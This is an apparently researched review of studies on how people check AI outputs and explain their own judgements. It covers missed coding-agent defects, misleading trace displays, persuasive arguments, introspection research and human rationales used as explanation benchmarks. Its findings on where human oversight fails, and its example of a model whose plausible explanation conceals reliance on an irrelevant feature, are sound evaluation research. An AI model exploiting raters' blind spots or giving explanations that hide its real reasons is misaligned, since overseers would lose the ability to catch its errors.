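In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how programmers miss errors. Their 36 participants used a coding agent, a model that edits files by itself, for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the visible checks did not catch. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

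The researchers traced what people had done in each case, and their counts account for all 43 failures.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a problem that the code did not have | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

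A rater who only had to pass or fail the code would have succeeded in the last four cases, so the detection rate was 45% and the repair rate was 39%.

Participants with more programming knowledge fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. The effect of time is harder to assess. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but repairing a defect takes time too. They could decide when to move on, and many seem to have stopped because they thought they had finished. The way the checks were presented encouraged this, because a passed check looks like proof that the code works, although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only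 basic functions.

### A faster way to miss the same errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display of a web-browsing agent's action trace could reveal errors. The trace is the record of the steps the agent took to reach an answer. The new display listed the requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

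People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, down from 271 with the ordinary trace. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught no more errors with the new display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their mean confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

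Lack of knowledge or time is an unlikely explanation, because participants could look anything up on the web, the five-minute limit was soft, and the average judgement took less than four minutes. The display is a more likely cause, because it put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace listed as met, even when the trace was wrong. In an earlier round with other designs, people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants in that round caught 39% of errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, but the designs were used with different tasks, which may account for part of the difference. Twelve people are also too few to rule out a modest benefit from the final display.

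### Planted grading errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people with more relevant experience. Twelve university-educated raters with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each score. The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original. Of these planted errors, 26 met the researchers' conditions for a fair test. The raters knew that the system could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

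Raters objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct scores. They could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, and were not simply suspicious of everything. Larger errors were easier to catch, but not by as much as one might expect:

| Size of planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

A four-point error replaces the lowest possible score with the highest, or the reverse, and raters still let almost half of these pass.

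Dong and colleagues discarded any planted error that required knowledge from outside the video, so ignorance of the subject should explain few of the misses. The raters had already watched each video and scored it themselves. Some may have deferred to a score that came with reasons. Others may have agreed with it, since the raters' own first scores agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38). The researchers also counted a neutral "3" as a miss, so the 56% counted as misses includes people who were undecided.

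### Arguments for and against

Many evaluators show raters a model's reasoning together with its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive reasoning affects people when the correct answer is known. Participants answered questions on science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. The model argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

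When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, which most raters of AI outputs also lack, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no clear difference between the two models. The questions were hard (students in a pilot test got 47% right, with two options per question), so participants had little knowledge to help them resist a good argument.

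Arguments affect people's judgements even on subjects they know well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. Raters read a model's argument for an answer, an argument against it or both, then rated the answer's plausibility on a five-point scale. The arguments contained no new evidence. The table shows how much higher people rated the benchmark's correct answer than a wrong one, calculated from the published averages for two sets of questions.

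| Argument shown with each answer | Social situations | General common sense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 points | 1.94 points |
| For the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point and slightly lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people doubt it.

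Plausibility has no strictly right answer, so a changed rating is not necessarily a mistake. An argument may remind a rater of a possibility they had overlooked. The ratings without arguments also came from an earlier study, which may explain part of the difference. But people rated the same answer higher or lower depending on which argument they saw, and lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain that when the subject is common sense. When raters see a model's reasoning, their ratings partly measure how persuasive that reasoning is.

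### What planted errors leave out

A detection rate depends on which errors the researchers chose. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, a difference in difficulty that the researchers had not noticed during piloting. With a different mixture of tasks, the overall figure of 39% could have been far higher or lower. Neither it nor the 44% for grading errors is a reliable estimate of the share of a model's natural mistakes that people would catch.

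Researchers can also plant only errors that they understand. One of the teaching videos contained a mistake that nobody had planted. It placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, but replication happens before the cell starts to divide. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they did not know enough to judge. Dong and colleagues learned of the mistake because the AI system pointed it out. An error that neither the raters nor the researchers recognise would count as a correct output.

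The frequency of errors is artificial too. Half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study were wrong, and four of every six programs in the coding study were defective at the start. One participant in the coding study began to suspect "a trap in the questions" after seeing the results of the first round. People who check a model that is usually right have less reason to stay alert. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the two. The second group had only six people.

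Even the "known" answer may be uncertain. Hosking and colleagues wrote their own answer key. Dong and colleagues relied on one researcher, who had read the AI system's comments before deciding on the correct scores. When researchers plant an error in an output, the rest of the output may contain other errors, so some apparent false alarms may identify real errors.

Most of the raters in these experiments were crowdworkers, students or office workers, and specialists may do better. The advanced programmers did, and the professionals who graded work for GDPval spent over an hour on each comparison rather than three minutes. But specialists also judge harder work, where errors are subtler and checking takes longer. Expertise is also narrow, and teaching experience did not help raters with meiosis. To find out whether specialists do better, researchers would need to plant errors in the specialists'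 own material and give them their usual time and tools.

### Agreement can rise while accuracy falls

A presentation that misleads one rater will probably mislead others in the same direction. When crowdworkers checked outputs for Hosking and colleagues, their Gwet's AC1 for factual errors was 0.64, which the researchers describe as good agreement. But the crowdworkers marked factual errors in only a few per cent of outputs, so most of their agreement was that an output had none.

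Showing everyone the same opinion has a similar effect. After the teachers saw the AI system's genuine scores, their alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Their accuracy seems to have improved too, but alpha would also have risen if they had all moved towards the same wrong score.

The reading experiment allows a rough calculation of how far agreement and accuracy can diverge, if we assume that all the wrong answers were equally convincing and that evaluators judged them independently. In the version trained on chatbot preferences, evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 70.2% afterwards, on the same questions.

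| Judgements of wrong answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator is right | 53% | 30% |
| Two evaluators agree | 50% | 58% |
| A majority of five accepts the wrong answer | 44% | 84% |

An evaluator who looked only at the second row would conclude that the raters had become more reliable.

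## Whether people know why they judged as they did

Evaluators often ask people for their reasons as well as their judgements. Keswani and colleagues recommended this as a way to find out why people's choices between kidney patients had changed, and some AI datasets use people's stated reasons as the standard for a model's explanations. A stated reason can serve as that standard only if it is the actual reason for the judgement. Suppose a rater prefers the second of two answers because it came second, but writes that it was clearer. If two models both predict this choice, the one that wrongly attributes it to clarity will score higher than the one that correctly attributes it to the order of the answers.

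To test the reason a person gives for a judgement, researchers need independent evidence of what caused it. They can secretly change one feature of the situation, measure whether judgements shift, and see whether people name that feature as a reason. They can swap the option a person chose for the one the person rejected, then ask why the person chose it. Or they can collect many choices from one person, estimate statistically how much each feature influenced them, and compare the estimates with the person's account.

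### Influences that people do not name

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer asked directly. Position also affected choices when 378 people compared four different nightgowns.

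In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs and later answered questions that some of the pairs were meant to influence. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, memorising the related pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

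People can also mistake an effect of their judgement for its cause. In one experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, when his coldness had made them dislike the traits. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers may have made a similar mistake when they marked more factual errors in responses that did not fit the prompt. If asked, they might well have said they disliked the responses because of the errors.

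The opposite mistake is to name a cause that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a John Updike novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. If a researcher had asked these students to highlight the passages that moved them, many would have agreed on one that had no detectable effect.

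Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would. If so, their reasons will be correct when the real cause is obvious. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application in which five facts varied, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at the interview. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers who had not read the application guessed how each fact would affect the judgements.

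| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows that grades are supposed to count, but observers guessed these influences just as accurately (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

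The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each one compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact. With so few pairs, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Similar answers from readers and observers also do not show that both were guessing, since one person can know a cause that another guesses correctly.

Group results are also weak evidence of whether a particular person was wrong. If the word pairs raised the share of students who said "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who said it would have said it anyway, and some of them may really have thought of their mother's laundry. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have been right to consider another cause more important, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They chose situations where they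 expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people often failed too. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

Most of these objections do not undermine the stockings result. The pairs were identical, so a difference in quality cannot have caused shoppers to prefer the right-hand side, yet they explained their choices without mentioning position.

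### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

Researchers can catch an individual giving a false reason by swapping the option they chose for another. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

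Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps analysed (13%) at the time. Including every swap they picked out in a later interview, the total was no more than 26%. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. The researchers call this failure to notice swaps "choice blindness".

Some participants justified the swapped choice with a feature that only the rejected face had. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say they picked her for her dark hair, which cannot have been the reason. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so their explanations still partly reflected their real reason. Many answers, such as "she has a nice face", would fit either photograph.

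Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged them to be as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of explanations. A researcher therefore can't use confidence or detail to pick out the genuine explanations. Asking people whether they would notice a swap doesn't help either, since 84% of the participants who had noticed nothing said that they would.

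The experiment does not show that people usually invent their reasons. In an ordinary choice, a person is holding the photograph they preferred, so even if they have forgotten their reason, they have a good chance of working it out again from the photograph. The swap removes that chance by leaving them with the photograph they rejected. Johansson and colleagues also roughly matched the faces for attractiveness, so many preferences may have been weak.

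Weak preferences or similar options cannot fully explain why people fail to notice that their choice was switched. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers tried their choice again and explained it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people also made the reverse mistake, confidently rejecting an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement. People seem to judge what they chose partly by what they remember doing.

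Raters of AI outputs are often in a similar position to the participants who held a photograph. They explain their choice with the chosen answer still on the screen, so they can write a convincing reason by describing what they see.

### What people were attending to

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to Nisbett and Wilson that people can reliably report thoughts they were attending to at the time. In their model, whatever a person attends to is held briefly in short-term memory, and someone who is thinking aloud can say it. A little later, the person has to retrieve it from long-term memory and may recover only part of it. If the person never attended to the information, they can only infer an answer.

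Ericsson and Simon argued that most of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review had called for such inferences. Some questions contained enough background for people to compose an answer without consulting their memory. Others were about something nobody could remember, such as why a person had behaved differently from a group they had never met. The student who said "Tide" faced the second kind of question, because nobody can remember what they would have said without the word pairs.

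They also objected that researchers had waited too long to ask. This objection is less convincing, because Nisbett and Wilson asked almost all their questions, including those to the shoppers, immediately after the judgement, often within seconds.

When people have a rule in mind, their reports can be extremely accurate. Ericsson and Simon cite a study in which people sorted cards and stated their rule on every trial. The participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another study, people's reasons were consistent with where they had placed the card on all but two of 1,962 trials. But these tasks require people to form a hypothesis and act on it, so they have put their reason into words before they judge. Someone who finds one essay more engaging than another may never have had such a rule.

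Both sides claimed support from a puzzle that the psychologist Norman Maier used in 1931. People had to tie together two hanging cords too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to weight one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said afterwards that the moving cord had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps mentioned the hint, and only people who had seen the answer all at once left it out. But Maier had also given some people a useless hint first, twirling a weight on a cord. They all credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped, which is hard to explain as just a gap in memory.

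Ericsson and Simon concede that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review contain little information about what people were attending to. The claim that people failed to name an influence because they never attended to it is therefore mostly conjecture. Whether the claim is true makes little difference to an evaluator, because an influence that people don't attend to still changes their rating and will be missing from the reason they give.

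Expert raters may be less able than novices to say how they reached a verdict, because with practice people carry out the steps of a task automatically and stop noticing them. Making experts explain their verdicts can also change those verdicts. In a study that Ericsson and Simon describe, clinical psychologists assessed the same kind of test profiles twice, and some had to talk through their reasoning the second time. These psychologists took two to three times as long as when they worked silently. Their two sets of judgements also fitted a single set of weights less well than did the judgements of colleagues who worked silently both times, which suggests that explaining changed how they weighed the evidence.

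### Stated weights and fitted weights

We can learn much more about why someone chooses as they do from a hundred of their choices than from one. If someone keeps picking the larger of two homes even when it has the worse kitchen, size must matter more to them than the kitchen. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used this idea to measure how well people know their own priorities. Their five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 observed someone else's.

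Each of the 723 made 100 choices between two options, which were homes to rent in two of the studies and films in a third. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The standard model gives every option a value:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

x is how the option scores on an attribute, and w is the weight the person gives that attribute. The researchers searched for the weights that best accounted for the person's 100 choices. They also fitted versions of the model for people who took shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of people used the full model.

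Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine stated weights with the nine fitted ones, then averaged these correlations. The table gives the averages. The figures for observers are calculated from the published differences between the two groups.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
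| Everyone who made choices | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Only people who used several attributes | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers | 0.63 | – | 0.32 |

About half of the participants in the home studies, and 15% in the film study, based their decisions on a single attribute. They could score a perfect 1.0 by naming that attribute, which is much easier than reporting nine different weights. Excluding them lowered the averages by only about 0.05, partly because their own scores were not perfect. The published figures imply that they averaged roughly 0.85 to 0.90 in the home studies.

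People who used several attributes might also have scored well by correctly reporting that they had ignored the rest. Morris and colleagues therefore dropped the attributes that people had given almost no weight, and the averages barely changed (0.75, 0.80 and 0.51). Participants knew which attributes they had used and something about their relative importance.

Participants were less accurate at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their combination of shortcuts, compared with 17% expected from guessing. For example, someone can know that size mattered most to them without knowing whether they weighed it against the kitchen or decided on size alone.

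The study compared participants with observers, which is the test that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for a more accurate account of that person's weights and method. The participants received no such bonus but were still more accurate. Memories of their own past could explain some of this advantage, since a person may know that they have always hated small homes. Morris and colleagues think memory is unlikely to explain all of it, though they do not claim to have ruled this out. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they observed. An evaluator who wants to use stated weights as a standard needs them to be accurate, however people arrived at them.

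The result surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, their average prediction was a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

### Why earlier studies found lower correlations

Researchers can measure how much weight people give each factor in a decision in different ways, such as by asking them or by analysing their choices. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, report that correlations between weights measured in different ways had typically ranged from 0.40 to 0.70. In their own four studies of school choice, the average correlations were 0.34 to 0.54. In 16% to 21% of decisions, the weights people stated would have led to a different school from the weights inferred from their choices.

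Part of the gap between these results and those of the home studies comes from measurement. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, 191 people each made only 14 choices among schools described by seven attributes. To see how well perfect self-knowledge would score, the researchers simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly. The average correlation was only 0.79 for the simulated people and 0.52 for the real ones. Dividing 0.52 by 0.79, as in the correction for attenuation, gives about 0.66. Real people also choose less consistently than simulated ones, so even 0.66 may understate their self-knowledge.

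The two teams also calculated their correlations differently. Morris and colleagues compared attributes within each person, to see whether the ones that mattered most to that person were the ones the person rated highest. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each attribute, to see whether those who said they gave it more weight than others actually gave it more. Suppose everyone gives graduation rates about half of the weight, test results about a third and parents' ratings the rest, and says so. Each person's stated and actual weights will correlate almost perfectly, but if nobody knows whether their own weight for graduation rates is 48% or 52%, the correlation across people will be close to zero. A shared sense of what matters in a home could therefore have raised the correlations in the home studies. Observers could draw on it too, which may be one reason they reached 0.63.

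Morris and colleagues also argue that older research assumed everyone weighed all the attributes, so a person who used a shortcut and said so could look mistaken. Even so, Nisbett and Wilson noted that almost all the studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers found some correspondence between stated and fitted weights. They attributed this to training, since a stockbroker can recite the textbook's weights without any insight into their own decisions. They suggested testing this by asking people for their weights before the task, or asking them to guess a colleague's. If those answers predict a person's choices as well as the weights the person reports afterwards, the later report adds nothing.

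The film study is a reason for caution about the higher figures. Its average of 0.57 is well within the older range, and its participants used the same procedure as those who chose homes. Real films with good dialogue probably tend to have good plots too, which makes it hard for a model to estimate the two weights separately. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from error in the fitted weights rather than in what people said.

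### Which reasons people can report

The experiments conflict much less once they are sorted by what people had to report.

| What people reported | Task and timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of position (Nisbett and Wilson) | One choice, asked at once | Nobody named it |
| Reason for a swapped choice (Johansson and colleagues) | One choice, asked seconds later | At most 26% of swaps detected |
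| Rule for sorting cards (studies cited by Ericsson and Simon) | Many choices, asked on every trial | Rule and action matched on over 99.8% of trials |
| Weights of listed attributes (Morris and colleagues) | 100 choices, asked at the end | Mean correlation of 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Method of combining attributes (Morris and colleagues) | 100 choices, asked at the end | 35% to 47% correct |

People are much better at reporting the rules and priorities they deliberately applied than influences they never considered relevant. Morris and colleagues gave participants a list of the nine attributes and asked about each one. They did not ask whether the home on the left had an advantage, and they randomised the positions so that it would not matter. Someone could report all nine weights perfectly without knowing that position affected their choices. A rater of AI answers may likewise be able to say that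 accuracy counted for more than tone, without knowing that they also favoured the longer answer or the one shown second. Asking raters is unlikely to reveal such influences, so evaluators should vary the order or length of the answers and see whether the ratings change.

The task in the home studies made reasons easier to put into words because a table labelled every candidate reason. Participants saw the same nine labels 100 times, after being told to pay attention to how they were choosing. A rater who reads two essays has to notice the relevant features unaided and may never name them. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has spelled the attribute out. Their results therefore give more reason to trust the weights a rater reports for a rubric with explicit headings than a rater's free-form reason for preferring one essay.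 Whether people can report their weights is also a separate question from how accurately they combine many cues.

Asking sooner helps most when the reason is a passing thought about one item. Asking the shoppers on the spot didn't help, and a delay did little harm in the home studies, where people described their priorities after nearly 12 minutes or more of choosing. People may forget the thought that decided a single close choice a minute later, but they can easily recall a stable priority because they have used it repeatedly.

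Even when raters explain their judgements accurately on average, a particular rater may not. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others. Some of this spread is noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes. To find out whose reasons to trust, an evaluator would have to compare each rater's stated weights with that rater's choices, which takes dozens of judgements per person on outputs whose features vary independently.

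## Human explanations as answer keys for model explanations

Many researchers use human reasons as the reference standard for a model's explanations. Evidence on self-knowledge shows that people often report their reasons inaccurately. Even accurate reports explain people's own judgements, and a model may have reached the same answer in a different way.

People usually highlight the words in a text that support its label, outline the relevant part of an image, or write a sentence or two of explanation. Researchers then measure how much the model's explanation overlaps with the human one. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had four language models classify film reviews, news articles about forced labour and evidence on climate claims. The models also picked out the words that supported their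 answers, a simple form of self-explanation. Other researchers use a saliency method, which calculates how much each word or pixel affected the model's output, and compare the result with the human highlights.

The human explanations often justify a label that someone else chose. For some of the film reviews, annotators received the correct label and had to find words that supported it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) points out the same weakness in e-SNLI, a well-known dataset of explanations for whether one sentence follows from another. The people who wrote its explanations had not chosen its labels.

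### How researchers score overlap

A common measure is intersection over union:

intersection over union = words that both highlighted / words that either highlighted

Suppose two people agree that this review is negative: "The plot makes no sense, the jokes fall flat and I walked out after an hour." One highlights "makes no sense" and "fall flat", and the other highlights "fall flat" and "walked out". Both have good reasons, but they share only two of the seven highlighted words, so their score is 2/7, or 0.29.

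If the first person's highlights are the standard, a model that gives the second person's reasons scores lower on this measure than a model that highlights the whole sentence.

| Score against the first person's highlights | Second person's highlights | Every word |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0 |

F1 combines the share of the model's words that are in the standard with the share of the standard's words that the model found. Brandl and Eberle preferred kappa, which gives no credit for highlighting everything, but the second person's sensible choice still scores only 0.23 on it.

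Using more annotators doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Brandl and Eberle averaged the annotators' highlights and applied a threshold of one half. If three people each highlight a different phrase, no word reaches the threshold and the combined rationale is empty. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech, instead uses the degree of agreement on each word, so a model can get some credit for a reason that only a minority of annotators gave.

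For images, *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) also uses the Pointing Game, which checks only whether the model's most influential pixel lies inside the region that people marked. A model can pass this check easily when the region is large. In the paper's test of three smile-detection models, the top pixel was on the person's skin more than 99% of the time for all three, although the models relied on different parts of the face.

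### How much human explanations vary

People agree on highlights much more for some tasks than for others. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 for the sentiment of film reviews, 0.64 for grammar and 0.46 for hate speech. The first two figures are probably inflated, because the annotators were checking highlights that a language model had proposed.

In Brandl and Eberle's study, the three people who annotated climate evidence had an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another. The models' kappas with the combined human highlights ranged from 0.12 to 0.24, which looks less like failure given how little the annotators agreed. The two kappas were calculated slightly differently, so they are only roughly comparable.

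Written explanations vary in content as well as wording. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. They sorted people's explanations into eight kinds of reason, such as a gap in the text or an inference from general knowledge.

In one of their examples, the first sentence describes an author who started with some hunches about how agencies go wrong, and the second says the hunches were unrealistic. One annotator chose "contradiction" because someone who writes about a topic probably knows enough to have realistic hunches. A second chose "contradiction" because the text did not state that the hunches were unrealistic. A third chose "neutral" for almost the same reason as the second, that the text has no information either way. The second annotator's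 reason was therefore closer to the third's than to the first's, even though the second had chosen the same label as the first.

Hong and colleagues compared four annotators in each of two datasets. The table gives the averages for pairs of annotators.

| | All four chose the same label | The four used all three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of reason, first dataset | 76% | 50% |
| Same kind of reason, second dataset | 62% | 54% |
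| Word overlap, first dataset | 35% | 32% |
| Word overlap, second dataset | 40% | 37% |

Even when all four people agreed on the label, a quarter to more than a third of pairs gave different kinds of reason. Some of these differences are errors in sorting the explanations, since a second person who sorted 100 from each dataset agreed with the first imperfectly (a kappa of about 0.8).

The word-overlap figures are a bigger problem for scoring explanations this way. Explanations shared almost as many words when people disagreed about the label as when they agreed, probably because everyone was writing about the same two sentences. A model could therefore argue for the wrong label and lose very little of its score.

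A benchmark's results can also depend on who wrote its explanations. One annotator relied on general knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. A model that reasons like the first annotator would look much worse when judged against the second annotator's explanations than against the first's.

Riedler and colleagues studied how a person's reasons change when they see a photograph instead of a caption describing it. Five annotators judged whether each of 225 statements followed from a caption, then judged the same statement against the photograph. The pattern of disagreement among annotators changed for 170 statements, and the researchers compared the 850 pairs of explanations for these statements.

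| What changed between caption and photograph | Pairs of explanations |
|---|---|
| Label and reason | 414 |
| Neither | 234 |
| Reason only | 157 |
| Other or unclear | 45 |

Where the label stayed the same between caption and photograph and the comparison was clear, people changed their reason in 157 of 391 cases (40%). A matching label is therefore poor grounds for reusing an explanation. The changes don't mean that people were inconsistent, because a photograph contains different evidence from a caption. According to Riedler and colleagues, most explanations in e-SNLI-VE, an existing image dataset, came from people who had worked with the captions. The rate of changed reasons in that dataset may be lower than 40%, because they chose statements for their own study that were especially sensitive to the switch between caption and photograph.

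### A convincing explanation can be false

The main objection to overlap scores, which better annotation would not answer, is that overlap with human reasons measures plausibility, or how convincing an explanation looks to people. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave an answer needs to measure faithfulness instead, which is how accurately the explanation reports what produced the answer.

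Bang and colleagues trained a smile detector on photographs in which hair colour almost always predicted whether someone was smiling, and the detector learned to rely on hair colour. An auditor might ask models like this one for explanations and judge them against the human standard, which is the mouth.

| What the model used | What it gives as its reason | Overlap with the human reason | Faithful? |
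|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | Mouth | High | Yes |
| Mouth | Hair | Low | No |
| Hair | Mouth | High | No |
| Hair | Hair | Low | Yes |

The last two models both rely on an irrelevant feature, but the one whose explanation omits it gets a high score, while the one whose explanation mentions it gets a low score. An audit should mark down the model that answers from hair colour but gives the human reason, because its explanation conceals the fault the auditor is looking for.

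*The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argues that developers should not optimise explanations for plausibility. People tend to assume that a decision is sensible if its explanation is. If a developer trains a system to produce human-looking explanations whether or not its decisions are right, users lose a way to spot its mistakes. Jin and colleagues would prefer explanations that look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong.

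Jin and colleagues also worry about models that are right for a reason nobody knows yet. A model that grades brain tumours might use a real connection between a tumour's grade and the tissue outside it. If doctors' outlines of the tumour are the standard, a faithful explanation of the model's grading would count as an error.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that plausibility depends on the reader. An explanation in technical language may convince a patient while a doctor sees that its reasoning is wrong. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that writing a good rationale is an achievement, but argues that it differs from identifying what caused a decision.

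### Human highlights that fail a model's tests

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, approached the question from the other direction. They took the human highlights that researchers had been using as a gold standard and put them through two tests of faithfulness. Let p be the probability that a model assigns to its original answer:

sufficiency = 1 − (p with the full text − p with the highlighted words alone)

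comprehensiveness = p with the full text − p with the highlighted words removed

Negative differences count as zero. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability that an online comment is a personal attack. The probability is 85% when the model is given only the highlighted insult and 80% when it is given only the rest of the comment. Sufficiency is 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.10. The insult alone was enough to produce the model's answer, but removing it lowered the probability only slightly, perhaps because the comment contains a second insult.

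Across six datasets, human highlights often scored poorly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four kinds of model tested. In five of the six datasets, they were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler, less accurate models.

Annotators caused some of the failures. One had to mark the evidence that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 but left out the album's title, which gave a sufficiency of 0.005. Another marked one insult in a comment but missed a second, so comprehensiveness was 0.001.

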